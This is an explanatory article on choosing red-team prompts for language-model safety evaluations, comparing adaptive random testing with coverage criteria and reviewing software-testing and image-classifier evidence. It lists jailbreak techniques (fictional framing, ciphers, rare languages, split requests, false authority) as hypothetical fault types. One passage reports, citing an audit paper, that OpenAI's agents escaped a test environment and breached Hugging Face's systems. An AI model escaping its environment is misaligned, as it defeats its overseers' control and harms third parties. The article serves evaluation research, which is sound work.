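# Choosing prompts for AI safety evaluations by input diversity instead of coverage criteria

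## What does choosing prompts for a safety evaluation involve?

A safety evaluation of a language model checks whether the model produces output it should not, such as instructions for making a weapon. The evaluator sends the model a set of written requests, called prompts, and decides which of the responses are unacceptable. Many of these prompts come from red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. People and other models can write far more of these prompts than an evaluator can check, so the evaluator has to choose which ones to use. Software engineers have long had the same problem, because most programs accept more inputs than anyone could try. Two of their methods have since spread to AI. One is to pick inputs that differ from each other, and the other is to pick inputs that exercise more of the system's internal parts.

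### A pool of 1,000 prompts and a budget of 100

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 red-team prompts, each written to provoke unsafe behaviour, but can run and judge only 100 of them. The 1,000 prompts are the prompt pool, the 100 the evaluator picks are the suite, and the model under test is the target model.

Real pools are about this size. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used six public sets of safety tests, including one of 1,000 hostile dialogues written by people, one of 400 harmful requests (HarmBench) and one of 5,694 prompts (AIR-Bench 2024). It estimates that running modern sets in full takes around 100,000 responses. An evaluator with one model to test and a cheap automatic check may do best to run all 1,000 prompts. The budget starts to matter when people have to read the responses, or when the evaluator has to repeat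 the evaluation for every new version of the model.

A response fails if it breaks the safety standard, and the oracle is whatever decides whether a response fails. The oracle for a sorting program is simple, since anyone can check that a list is in order. The nearest equivalent for safety would be an expert applying a written policy to every response. In practice, evaluators mostly use a judge, which is a model or classifier that labels responses and sometimes gets them wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what the oracle would decide, which the evaluator wants to know, from what the judge decides, which is all the evaluator observes. In the running example, we assume the judge makes no mistakes.

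The attack success rate is the share of red-team prompts judged to have caused a failure. If the judge flags 7 responses to the suite of 100 prompts, the rate is 7%. The rate depends heavily on how many tries each prompt gets. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from an earlier study and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, on a setting that makes its responses vary a lot. They counted a prompt as successful if any of its 50 responses was a failure, and got a rate of 83%. The earlier study had reported 31% for the same model and prompts, with one response each. The judges were not identical, but the number of tries surely accounts for most of the difference. The rate also depends on whether the prompts really test the policies they are supposed to test. Some of the 160 were requests such as tips for using adult dating apps, and answering them doesn't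 violate those policies under any reasonable reading. In the running example, every prompt is a real test of the standard and is sent to the target model once.

A fault is the weakness that causes failures. In an ordinary program it is a defect in the code, and *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) points out that one defect can cause any number of failures. A language model has no faulty line of code, so the word is used more loosely. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) describes a classification task in which the model mistook descriptions of companies for descriptions of buildings, apparently because the texts mentioned locations. Each wrong label is a failure, and the confusion over locations is the fault. Likewise, a model that refuses a dangerous request when it is made plainly, but complies when it is put inside a short story,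 may fail on dozens of story prompts for the same reason.

### What the suite is for

Suppose the target model would fail on 40 of the 1,000 prompts (4%) if the evaluator ran them all. Low rates like this are common. In the data of Spagliardi and colleagues, 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the 1,000 hostile dialogues. Suppose also that five faults cause the 40 failures: fictional framing accounts for 25, requests in a rarely used language for 8, requests in a simple cipher for 4, requests broken into innocent-looking steps for 2, and a false claim of authority for 1. The evaluator knows none of this in advance.

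Whether a suite of 100 prompts is good depends on what the evaluator wants from it. One aim is to find failures early, which Chen and colleagues measure by the average number of tests needed to reach the first failure. Another is to find many distinct faults, since each is likely to need its own repair. An evaluator may also want to estimate how often the model fails, for instance to decide whether it is fit for release. The table compares three suites the evaluator might draw from the pool. All figures are hypothetical, and the prompts in each suite are run in random order.

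| Suite of 100 prompts | Failures | First failure, on average | Distinct faults | Attack success rate (whole pool: 4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the fiction prompts | 25 | 4th prompt | 1 | 25% |
| Prompts of many different kinds | 7 | 13th prompt | 5 | 7% |
| Random draw | about 4 | 24th prompt | about 2 | about 4% |

An evaluator who remembers that earlier models failed on fictional prompts might pick the fiction suite. It produces a failure almost at once and 25 in all, but it reveals only one of the five faults. Anyone who took its 25% failure rate as the model's general rate would overestimate it by a factor of six. The mixed suite reveals all five faults, but its failure rate is also too high because it contains a larger share of the rare, successful kinds of attack than the pool does. The figures are based on the assumption that variety works as its advocates hope, which needs to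 be tested by experiment. The random suite is slow to produce failures and has only a one-in-ten chance of including the single prompt that exposes the false-authority fault. However, its failure rate is right on average, with a standard deviation of just under two percentage points.

The 25 similar failures still have some value. Yoon and colleagues argue that several failures of one kind help developers see the pattern and correct it, which is harder to do from a single odd response. Evaluators therefore have reason to settle their aim before comparing selection rules. A rule that repeatedly picks prompts exposing the same weakness will find fewer distinct faults, but it may still be what a developer needs at the time.

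Software engineers have long distinguished the estimating aim from the other two. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) calls the search for faults debug testing, which deliberately favours hard, diverse or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing instead estimates how often the system would fail in use. In Adams's classic study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. By Zhao's arithmetic, removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of faults found is therefore poor evidence of how often a system fails.

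The random suite's 4% estimates the failure rate only on the pool of attacks, which is very different from the mixture of requests that ordinary users send. To estimate the failure rate in use, the evaluator would need to sample from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the system receives in operation, or correct for the difference afterwards.

### Three rules for filling the suite

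Random selection is the baseline. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines random testing as drawing inputs according to a fixed probability distribution. In the running example, the tester draws 100 of the 1,000 prompts without repeats, giving each an equal chance. This is easy and keeps the tester's hunches out of the choice, but it ignores everything the tester knows, including the results of earlier tests. Any cleverer rule takes more effort, so it has to beat random selection to be worth using.

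Beating random selection is sometimes hard. Spagliardi and colleagues wanted small subsets of prompts that would rank models by safety in the same order as the full test set. On AIR-Bench 2024, their adaptive method reached a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full results using six prompts per model, against 0.73 for six random prompts. On HarmBench, with 17 prompts, the adaptive method scored 0.90 and random selection 0.92. These figures do not carry over directly to finding models' failures, which is a different task from ranking them, but they suggest that the margin over random selection depends a good deal on the prompt pool.

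Coverage-guided selection comes from testing ordinary code, where it is used because a test cannot reveal a defect in a line it never runs. For example, a short function might compute an average score, with an optional bonus.

```
def average_score(total, count, bonus):
    if bonus:
        total = total + 5
    return total / count
```

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. A single test with a total of 90, a count of 3 and the bonus switched on runs every statement in this function, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is stricter and measures the share of decision outcomes that the tests exercise. The `if` has two possible outcomes and this test exercises one, so branch coverage is 50%. A second test with the bonus switched off raises it to 100%. Full branch coverage implies full statement coverage, but the first test shows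 that the reverse is not true.

A coverage criterion is a score of this kind that measures how much of a system's internal structure a suite has exercised. To select tests with one, the tester records which parts each candidate exercises and keeps adding the candidate that exercises the most parts not yet reached. This approach can miss failures. In the same four lines, two tests cover every branch, but neither reveals that the function crashes when the count is zero. Chen and colleagues note more generally that proofs that one kind of coverage implies another do not translate directly into an ability to detect failures.

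Statement coverage is little help in choosing prompts for a language model, because the program that runs the model executes nearly the same statements for every prompt. The first prompt in the suite would bring coverage close to its maximum, and the other 99 would add almost nothing. Researchers count internal activity instead, such as which of the network's artificial neurons become active (neuron coverage). *RACC* (2026) proposes criteria specifically for safety prompts, computed from the model's hidden states, which are the intermediate numbers it produces on the way to a response. In the running example, the evaluator would have to run all 1,000 prompts through the target model and record its internal activity before choosing 100, so this kind of selection reduces the work of judging responses but saves much less on running the model.

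Diversity-based selection uses only the inputs, and each step adds a prompt unlike those already run. The reasoning is that similar inputs tend to pass or fail together, so the next failure is more likely to be far from the prompts that have passed. Adaptive random testing is the best-known method based on this idea.

### Who can see inside the model

The question is whether an evaluator who chooses safety prompts for their diversity can do as well as one who chooses them for coverage. This is harder to answer when another model wrote the pool of prompts and no reliable oracle exists. No published experiment seems to have compared adaptive random testing with a coverage criterion on safety prompts. Yoon and colleagues tried a version of adaptive random testing on language models, but they used ordinary tasks such as arithmetic and text classification, and compared it with random selection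 and another diversity method. The experiments in *RACC* use safety prompts and compare coverage criteria with each other. Any answer has to be inferred from a combination of studies like these.

The answer matters most to people outside the companies that build the models, because coverage requires a view of the target model's internals, which outside testers seldom have. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box access, where the tester can send prompts and read responses, from grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access, which gives a full view. They report that external evaluators often get only black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey- and white-box access as "currently highly limited" and notes that even black-box access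 depends on the developer's discretion. Yoon and colleagues could not use coverage even for comparison, because they tested closed models from OpenAI and could not see the internals.

Companies have reasons to withhold model internals, which can expose trade secrets and private data, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The paper also describes how limited access was after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices, and they could not query the main model involved.

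Outside testers may be gaining more access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, reports that the heads of leading AI companies have committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the terms fall short of that commitment. In any case, a handful of embedded teams would not change the access that most outside testers have.

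Access to a model's internals does not necessarily help an auditor. Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power across three tasks. Access mattered most for detecting lies and manipulated evidence, but the number of queries and computing power mattered more for measuring a classifier's fairness. None of the tasks was choosing prompts, so it is still unclear how much access helps with that. If diversity finds as many failures as coverage does, an outside tester with black-box access is at little disadvantage when choosing the 100 prompts. But outside testers would have a concrete argument for access to the internals if coverage finds failures that diversity misses.

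## How does adaptive random testing work, and when does it beat random choice?

Adaptive random testing (ART) draws several inputs at random and runs only the one farthest from the inputs already run. On small numerical programs, it often reaches the first failure with 30–50% fewer tests than random selection. It relies on failing inputs being close together, and can do much worse than random selection when each input has many dimensions. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 140 papers on the method and listed as a common misconception the belief that it should always replace random testing.

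### The algorithm

Researchers have studied one version more than any other, the fixed-size-candidate-set algorithm of Chen, Leung and Mak (2004). It has five steps:

1. Run one input drawn at random.
2. Draw a fixed number of new inputs at random. These are the candidates.
3. Measure the distance from each candidate to every input already run, and keep the smallest of these distances.
4. Run the candidate whose smallest distance is the largest, and discard the others.
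5. Go back to step 2, and stop at the first failure or when the budget runs out.

The reference set consists of the inputs already run. Chen, Leung and Mak tried between 2 and 100 candidates per step. More candidates meant fewer tests before the first failure, but going beyond 10 made little difference, so most studies use 10.

Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, the tester has already run 0.20 and 0.70, and the next three candidates are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.90.

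| Candidate | Distance to 0.20 | Distance to 0.70 | Nearest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The tester runs 0.45, adds it to the reference set and draws three new candidates. Some variants use the average distance instead of the nearest. Here the average would favour 0.90, which is far from 0.20 but fairly close to 0.70. The nearest distance is better at keeping new tests away from every input that has already passed.

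To use the algorithm on the pool of 1,000 prompts, an evaluator would draw 10 unused prompts at each step and run the one least like the prompts already run. This requires a way to measure the distance between texts. Chen and colleagues argue that a distance should estimate how likely two inputs are to share failure behaviour. If the distance carries no such information, the algorithm is effectively choosing at random, but with more computation.

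The 2004 algorithm stops at the first failure, so its reference set contains only inputs that passed. An evaluator with a budget of 100 prompts would continue past that point and have to decide whether to add prompts that caused failures to the reference set. Adding them steers later choices away from weaknesses already found, which suits a search for distinct faults, while leaving them out allows the evaluator to collect more examples of the same weakness.

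### Counting tests to the first failure

The failure rate θ is the share of all possible inputs that cause a failure. The F-measure, F, is the expected number of tests up to and including the first failure. For random testing with replacement, where the tester may draw the same input twice, F = 1/θ. This is because the tester always runs one test, and with probability 1 − θ it passes and the search starts again, so F = 1 + (1 − θ)F.

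The running example has a failure rate θ of 4%, so the F-measure is 25. Drawing without repeats from a pool of 1,000 lowers it slightly, to 24.4. These are averages, and single runs vary widely. Liu and Chen (2016), in *Randomized Quasi-Random Testing*, note that a random run may need anything from one test to more than 10/θ, or 250 tests here. An evaluator usually gets only one run, so they can't average out this variation as experimenters can over thousands of runs.

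Chen, Leung and Mak preferred the F-measure to two older measures. One is the expected number of failures found, which can be high even when every failure comes from the same fault. The other, the P-measure, is the probability of finding at least one failure, so it doesn't distinguish a suite that finds one failure from a suite that finds twenty. They also argued that programmers normally stop to fix the first failure before testing further. A safety evaluator is more likely to run the whole suite, and the F-measure gives little information about how many distinct faults the suite reveals.

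### Why failures have to be close together

A failure region is a set of neighbouring inputs that all cause failures. Chen, Leung and Mak give the example of a program that takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 10. The programmer meant to write `x + y > 4` but wrote `x + y > 3`. The program fails when the sum is above 3 and no more than 4, a diagonal band covering 3.5% of the inputs. It passes on (2.2, 2.2). Running (2.1, 2.1) next is nearly a wasted test, because an input so close to one that passed will probably pass too.

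Testers distinguish three failure patterns. In a block pattern, the failures fill one or a few compact regions. In a strip pattern, they form a long, thin region, like the diagonal band. In a point pattern, they are single inputs or tiny regions scattered over the whole input space. ART can't exploit a point pattern, because a passing test gives almost no information about nearby inputs.

The evidence that failures cluster comes mainly from numerical programs. Chen and colleagues cite a study of control software for nuclear reactors in which virtually every fault caused failures in one contiguous region of the input space. They also cite similar findings from a small sample of other numerical programs. These findings don't show whether a language model's failures cluster in the same way, which would depend on how the evaluator measures distance between prompts.

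Contiguous failure regions are not enough for ART to beat random testing. In *Is Euclidean Distance the best Distance Measurement for Adaptive Random Testing?*, Huang, Cui and colleagues simulated faulty programs by placing failure regions at random in an artificial input space. The table gives their results for a failure rate of 0.1% and Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Each figure is the F-measure of ART divided by that of random testing, so a figure below 1 means that ART needed fewer tests.

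| Number of inputs (dimensions) | Block | Strip | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 2.87 | 1.01 | 2.85 |

With two inputs, ART saved 36% of the tests on a block but only 4% on a strip, even though the strip is contiguous and the pattern that Chen, Leung and Mak used to motivate the method. The strip is probably too thin for ART to help much. A strip that crosses a square and covers 0.1% of its area is only about a thousandth as wide as the square. After several hundred tests, neighbouring tests are still dozens of times farther apart than that, so spacing them out hardly changes the chance of hitting the strip.

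ART's advantage also depends on the number of separate failure regions. Liu and Chen simulated up to 100 regions of equal size and found that ART had no significant advantage when there were many. The advantage returned when one region was much larger than the rest, and grew with that region's share of the failures. In the running example, fictional framing causes 25 of the 40 failures. This would favour ART if the failing fiction prompts are close to each other under the chosen distance, but they may be scattered across the pool if that distance mostly reflects a prompt's topic.

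### The original experiment

Chen, Leung and Mak tested 12 published numerical programs of 30 to 200 statements, each taking one to four numbers as input. They planted three to nine errors in each program, for example by swapping one arithmetic operator for another. Between 0.03% and 0.18% of inputs caused failures. They used the unmodified program as the oracle, so there was no doubt about which outputs were wrong. For each program they ran both methods 3,000 times, starting each pair of runs from the same random input. The table shows the average number of tests to the first failure for seven of the programs.

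| Program | Inputs | Random testing | ART | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EL2 | 4 | 1,431 | 686 | 52% |
| CEL | 4 | 3,065 | 1,608 | 48% |
| TANH | 1 | 558 | 307 | 45% |
| PLGNDR | 3 | 2,742 | 1,807 | 34% |
| GAMMQ | 2 | 1,220 | 1,081 | 11% |
| GOLDEN | 3 | 1,861 | 1,830 | 2% |
| SNCNDN | 2 | 636 | 629 | 1% |

The saving was between 34% and 52% on nine of the 12 programs. On GOLDEN and SNCNDN it was too small to distinguish from chance. ART did no worse than random choice on any program, but the programs were tiny, with few inputs and a perfect oracle.

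Later work has not always accounted for chance as carefully. Huang, Sun and colleagues found that only 26 of 73 papers with experiments on real programs used statistical tests, and that nearly half of such papers ran each method 100 times or fewer. Because single runs vary so much, small differences between methods in those papers deserve little weight.

### No method can save much more than half

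Researchers built many versions of ART on different principles, and the best all reduced the F-measure by around 50% compared with random testing. Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, proved that this is close to the limit. They imagined a tester who knows the failure region's size, shape and orientation but not its location, and so treats every location as equally likely. Even this tester cannot bring the F-measure below half that of random testing with replacement.

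A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1 and the failures fill a single interval of length 0.04. Ignoring the two ends of the range, each test has a 4% chance of landing in the interval. The best plan is to space the tests 0.04 apart, so that no two tests rule out the same location for the interval. This takes 25 tests, exactly one of which hits. The hit is equally likely to be any of the 25, so on average it comes at the 13th test. Random testing needs 25 tests on average, because some of its tests rule out locations that earlier tests already covered. As the failure interval gets smaller, the average for evenly spaced tests approaches half the average for random testing.

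Chen and colleagues report that the limit also holds for several contiguous regions. The 52% saving on EL2 is consistent with this limit, since the difference from 50% is within sampling error. A method can also beat the limit on a particular program if the failures are where it tends to select test inputs, because the limit is an average over all possible failure locations.

The proof assumes that the tester knows nothing about where failures lie. In the running example, the fiction suite relied on such knowledge, and its first failure came far earlier than spreading prompts out could achieve. The mixed suite's first failure came at about the 13th prompt, roughly as early as can be expected from spreading alone.

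Coverage may therefore have an advantage over diversity. Coverage criteria use information about the system's internals, which the proof leaves out, so the limit does not apply to them. Whether coverage does better in practice depends on whether that information helps locate failures. The limit also applies only to finding failures, not to how many distinct faults a diverse suite can reveal.

### When distances cost more than tests

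The most damaging criticism of ART was that it required too much computation. Choosing each new test requires comparing ten candidates with every earlier test, so 1,000 tests require about 5 million distance calculations and 10,000 tests require about 500 million. In *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) used nearly ten trillion test cases to examine 3,727 mutated programs, which are copies of ordinary programs with small errors added deliberately. They concluded that ART was "highly inefficient even on trivial problems" once they counted the time spent calculating distances.

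Their best-known example is a program that takes the lengths of three sides and decides what kind of triangle they make. *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2024) reports the results for one mutated version, which failed on about 1 in 66,000 inputs. Random testing exposed the error in 10.3 milliseconds on average, while ART took 47.7 minutes, nearly 280,000 times as long. The number of tests the two methods needed did not differ significantly, so the distance calculations had no detectable benefit in this case.

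Arcuri and Briand also objected that earlier studies had used unrealistically high failure rates. The rates in the 2004 experiment were between 22 and 120 times that of the triangle program. High rates favor ART because the search ends before the number of distance calculations becomes unmanageable. Even with a small fixed number of tests, where the distances take little computation, Arcuri and Briand found that ART was only slightly more likely than random testing to expose a failure. At the triangle program's failure rate, 50 random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the error, so a tester who doubled that chance would still almost certainly miss it.

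They also worked out when ART would pay for itself. Suppose it halves the number of tests, which is about the best it can do. With k candidates per step, running a test must then take longer than

k × (1/(2θ) − 1) / 2

distance calculations. For the triangle program, with ten candidates, this comes to about 165,000. Arcuri and Briand thought it very unlikely that a test would be so slow. At the running example's failure rate of 4%, the threshold is only about 58 distance calculations, which is usually much less work than getting and judging a response from a language model.

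The objection about overhead is therefore much weaker for safety prompts. However, according to Biagiola and colleagues, Arcuri and Briand also proved that ART's advantage over random testing shrinks as the failure rate rises. With a 4% failure rate, 100 random prompts already have a 98% chance of including at least one failure, so ART could raise that chance by only about 2 percentage points.

In *Testing insights*, Bertrand Meyer replied on behalf of a group at ETH Zurich whose work Arcuri and Briand had criticised. The group's method, ARTOO, applied ART to object-oriented programs and took 1.6 times as long as random testing to find the first fault. Meyer pointed out that the group had stated this overhead repeatedly in its paper, and in bold type. But he agreed with the main point, that the number of faults found in a given time matters more than the number of tests.

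Meyer himself objected to planted errors, such as a plus swapped for a minus, because they resemble typing mistakes, which compilers and simple tests catch easily, whereas the faults that matter come from errors in the programmer's reasoning. His group tested only delivered software with real faults, so the complaint about simulations and unrealistic failure rates did not apply to its work.

The objection is reasonable, though Meyer admitted he knew of no good empirical studies on the point. It counts equally against the 2004 experiment, which planted errors of the same kind and is one of the main pieces of evidence for ART. It doesn't affect the estimate of how much computation ART needs, because the number of distance calculations does not depend on how an error got into the program.

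Barus, Chen and colleagues (2016) tried to reduce the computation that adaptive random testing needs in *A Cost-Effective Random Testing Method for Programs with Non-Numeric Inputs*. They described each input by a set of categories, such as the type of payment in a transaction, and kept a running count of the tests in each. If 60 of 100 earlier tests used credit cards, the program can calculate from the counts that a new credit-card test differs from 40 of them in payment type, without comparing it with all 100. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of tests instead of its square. Their method did significantly better than random testing on 10 of 14 programs, and about as well on three others.

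Biagiola and colleagues applied a similar idea to text. Their method counts short sequences of characters in all the earlier inputs and picks the candidate that makes the overall mix of sequences most varied. They tried it on a small palindrome checker with a planted error. When the error affected about 1 string in 66,000, their method needed about 6,200 tests to find it, and random testing needed about 64,000.

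A tenfold saving is far beyond Chen and Merkel's limit, so the measure of variety presumably happened to favour the kind of string that failed, which it might not do for another program. When 1% of strings failed, the new method needed 123 tests, compared with 100 for random testing and 48 for the older, slower form of ART. Failure rates of around 1% or more are common in safety testing, so the faster method's success on very rare failures is little reason to expect it to help there.

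### Edges and high dimensions

ART tends to choose inputs near the edge of the input space because there are no tests beyond it. In the worked example, with tests at 0.20 and 0.70, the widest gap is between the two tests, and its midpoint, 0.45, is 0.25 from each. The input 1.00 is 0.30 from the nearest test, so ART would run 1.00 if both 0.45 and 1.00 were candidates.

ART's bias toward the edge of the input space matters little in one dimension, but the edge takes up more of the space as dimensions are added. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1, 10% of inputs are within 0.05 of an end in one dimension. In ten dimensions, 65% of inputs are that close to an end of at least one dimension. ART therefore places most of its tests near the edge and few in the middle. In simulations by Huang, Cui and colleagues, ART lost its advantage on block-shaped failure regions at about five dimensions, and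 needed nearly three times as many tests as random selection at ten.

This loss is partly due to where the simulations placed the failures. A ten-dimensional cube that fills 0.1% of the input space has sides just over half as long as those of the space itself. It must contain the exact centre wherever it is placed, so a tester who began there would find a failure at once. ART does badly because it favours the edge over the centre. Real failures may be nowhere near the centre, in which case favouring the edge does less harm or even helps. This may be why the 2004 experiment found savings of around 50% on two programs with four inputs, where the simulations suggest only about 10%.

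Straight-line distance also becomes less informative in high dimensions. Distances between random points in a 1,000-dimensional cube typically differ from their average by only about 2%, so the farthest of ten candidates is barely farther than the others.

Several remedies exist, but most require inputs to be lists of numbers. Huang, Sun and colleagues describe a version of ART that draws more of its candidates from the centre. Huang, Cui and colleagues tried other distance formulas, but at ten dimensions the best one only made ART about equal to random selection. Liu and Chen used sequences designed to fill a space evenly, with some randomness added. Their method beat random testing on a single compact failure region in every case they simulated, up to ten dimensions. But it generates new points from coordinates, and an evaluator with a fixed pool of prompts cannot get a prompt at an arbitrary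 point.

These results matter for text because language encoders typically represent each prompt as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The simulations do not carry over directly, since real prompts are not spread evenly through a cube and may vary in far fewer ways than the length of the list suggests. A set of prompts has no walls, but ART would probably choose its outliers early. In the running example, these might be the prompts in cipher or in a rarely used language, which expose faults that a random draw could easily miss. In a messier pool, they might be garbled text that would waste test runs.

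Liu and Chen also found that ART did about as well as random testing when failures depended on only some of a program's inputs, because tests that are spread out overall can still be bunched together in the dimensions that matter. This may be the more troublesome finding for text, since a language model's failures may depend on how a request is framed, while most of the distance between two prompts comes from their subject.

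### Diversity also raised code coverage

In ordinary programs, testers could get both diversity and coverage. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2013), in *Code Coverage of Adaptive Random Testing*, compared ART with random testing on ten UNIX utilities, including programs that sort files and print calendars. They measured the distance between two inputs by counting the categories in which the inputs differed, such as options or types of data. For suites of 1 to 1,000 tests, they recorded statement coverage, decision coverage, and two measures of how thoroughly the tests exercised the program's use of its data.

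With small suites, ART generally covered more of the program than the same number of random tests, though random testing was marginally better on one data measure for one program. ART also detected more planted errors. With large suites, the two methods performed about equally because both had covered nearly everything that could be reached. ART therefore helped most when few tests could be run, which is also when an evaluator most needs a good selection rule.

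The distance raised coverage because inputs that differ in the right ways make a program do different things, and so run different parts of its code. But building the distance took a good deal of knowledge about each program. The researchers drew up the categories by hand from the program's specification, and for some programs they also had to read the source code. A distance built with less knowledge of what a program does might not raise coverage as much.

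Biagiola and colleagues found a similar pattern in six web applications, where they counted how many of the possible moves between pages each method reached in eight hours. On the two simplest applications, random testing had the highest average coverage, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also counted the moves that only one method reached. On average across the six applications, their character-sequence method, adapted to sequences of actions, found four times as many of these as random testing.

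Some testers have combined the two approaches. Huang, Sun and colleagues describe a version of ART that draws random candidates until they reach a chosen level of code coverage, then uses distance to decide which one to run. Neither the UNIX study nor the web study compared ART with tests chosen to maximise coverage, so they don't show which approach would find more failures.

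## On image classifiers, did diversity or neuron coverage track failures better?

Diversity tracked the number of distinct faults a suite of images exposed slightly better than neuron coverage did. Neither tracked how many images the classifier got wrong. The main evidence comes from *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021), which found correlations of about 0.3 between diversity and faults. It measured both with the same image features, which may have inflated the result. Most of the research on this question dates from 2017 to 2023 and used networks that are tiny by current standards.

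### From lines of code to neurons

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixels and assigns a probability to each of several classes, such as the ten digits. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes on a result, called its activation.

Code coverage is as little help for image classifiers as it is for language models. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten random images ran every line of the code but activated at most 34% of the neurons, so the paper proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines.

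Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the suite. For a suite T and a threshold t,

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of neurons)

Here out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer.

For example, suppose a tiny network takes an image with two pixels, a and b, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and should report an edge when their brightness differs by more than 0.5. The network has four neurons, and any negative result counts as 0.

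| Neuron | Activation | Image (1, 0) | Image (0, 1) | Image (1, 1) | Image (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | a − b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| n2 | b − a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| n3 | a + b − 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| n4 | 1 − a − b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network outputs "edge" when n1 + n2 is above 0.7. With an activation threshold of 0.5, the first image activates one of the four neurons, so neuron coverage is 25%. Each further image activates another neuron, so coverage reaches 100% with all four images. The network classifies all four correctly.

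But the network's cutoff is 0.7 when it should be 0.5. On the image (0.8, 0.2), the difference is 0.6, so the network wrongly reports no edge. This image activates exactly the same neuron as (1, 0), so a tester using neuron coverage has no reason to run it.

### Finer criteria

Researchers soon proposed criteria that record more than whether a neuron was active. One of these, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of activations that each neuron showed during training into k equal sections. *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers* (Piat, Fadili and Jurie, 2023) defines the score as the share of all these sections that the test suite reaches.

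Suppose k is 4 and each neuron in the tiny network ranges from 0 to 1. The four images reach only the lowest and highest sections of each neuron, which is 8 of the 16 sections. The failing image (0.8, 0.2) would add one more, because n1 takes the value 0.6. The image (0.9, 0.5) would add two, because n1 and n3 both take the value 0.4, but the network classifies that image correctly. A tester who always ran the image that added the most coverage would pick (0.9, 0.5) over the failing image.

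Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. With k set to 1, the four images already score 100%, since each neuron is the most active in its layer for one of them. Two related criteria, neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage, count activations outside the range seen in training.

Surprise coverage uses the whole pattern of activations instead of one neuron at a time. It scores each input by how unusual its pattern is compared with those from the training data. One version measures the distance to the training patterns, and another estimates how likely the pattern is given those patterns. The tester divides the range of surprise scores into buckets, and surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one input. A test suite scores well if its inputs cover the whole range from familiar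 to very strange.

### Why a neuron is not a branch

The case for neuron coverage rests on an analogy with ordinary code. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still argues that covering more statements makes a tester more likely to find a problem, so a tester of neural networks should check that inputs have exercised the neurons.

One weakness of the analogy is that it holds only if inputs that cover the same part of the system pass or fail together. This is only roughly true of ordinary code, as with the averaging function that crashes on a count of zero. It is less true of neural networks, where the output depends on many neurons' activations at once. The extreme case is an adversarial example, an image that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make the classifier get it wrong.

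Another weakness of neuron coverage is that the tester chooses the threshold above which a neuron counts as active, whereas a program either takes a branch or doesn't. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the coverage of 100-image suites on eight networks. Average coverage was 86% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75. Unlike a line of code that never runs, a neuron below the threshold may also still affect the output.

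### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They started with suites of 100 images and used two standard attack algorithms, which alter images until a classifier gets them wrong. They added a reward to these algorithms for spreading activation more evenly over each layer, which raised neuron coverage. By varying the strength of the reward and other settings, they produced 2,095 suites for networks that read digits, recognised objects or steered a car.

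They then calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Most were weak, 33 were negative, and only two were strongly positive. On average, the attacks succeeded 65% of the time with no reward for coverage and 35% with the largest reward.

Part of that fall comes from the method itself, since requiring an attack to also even out the activations leaves fewer ways to fool the network. The experiment is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about choosing tests from a fixed pool, where the tester does not alter the inputs.

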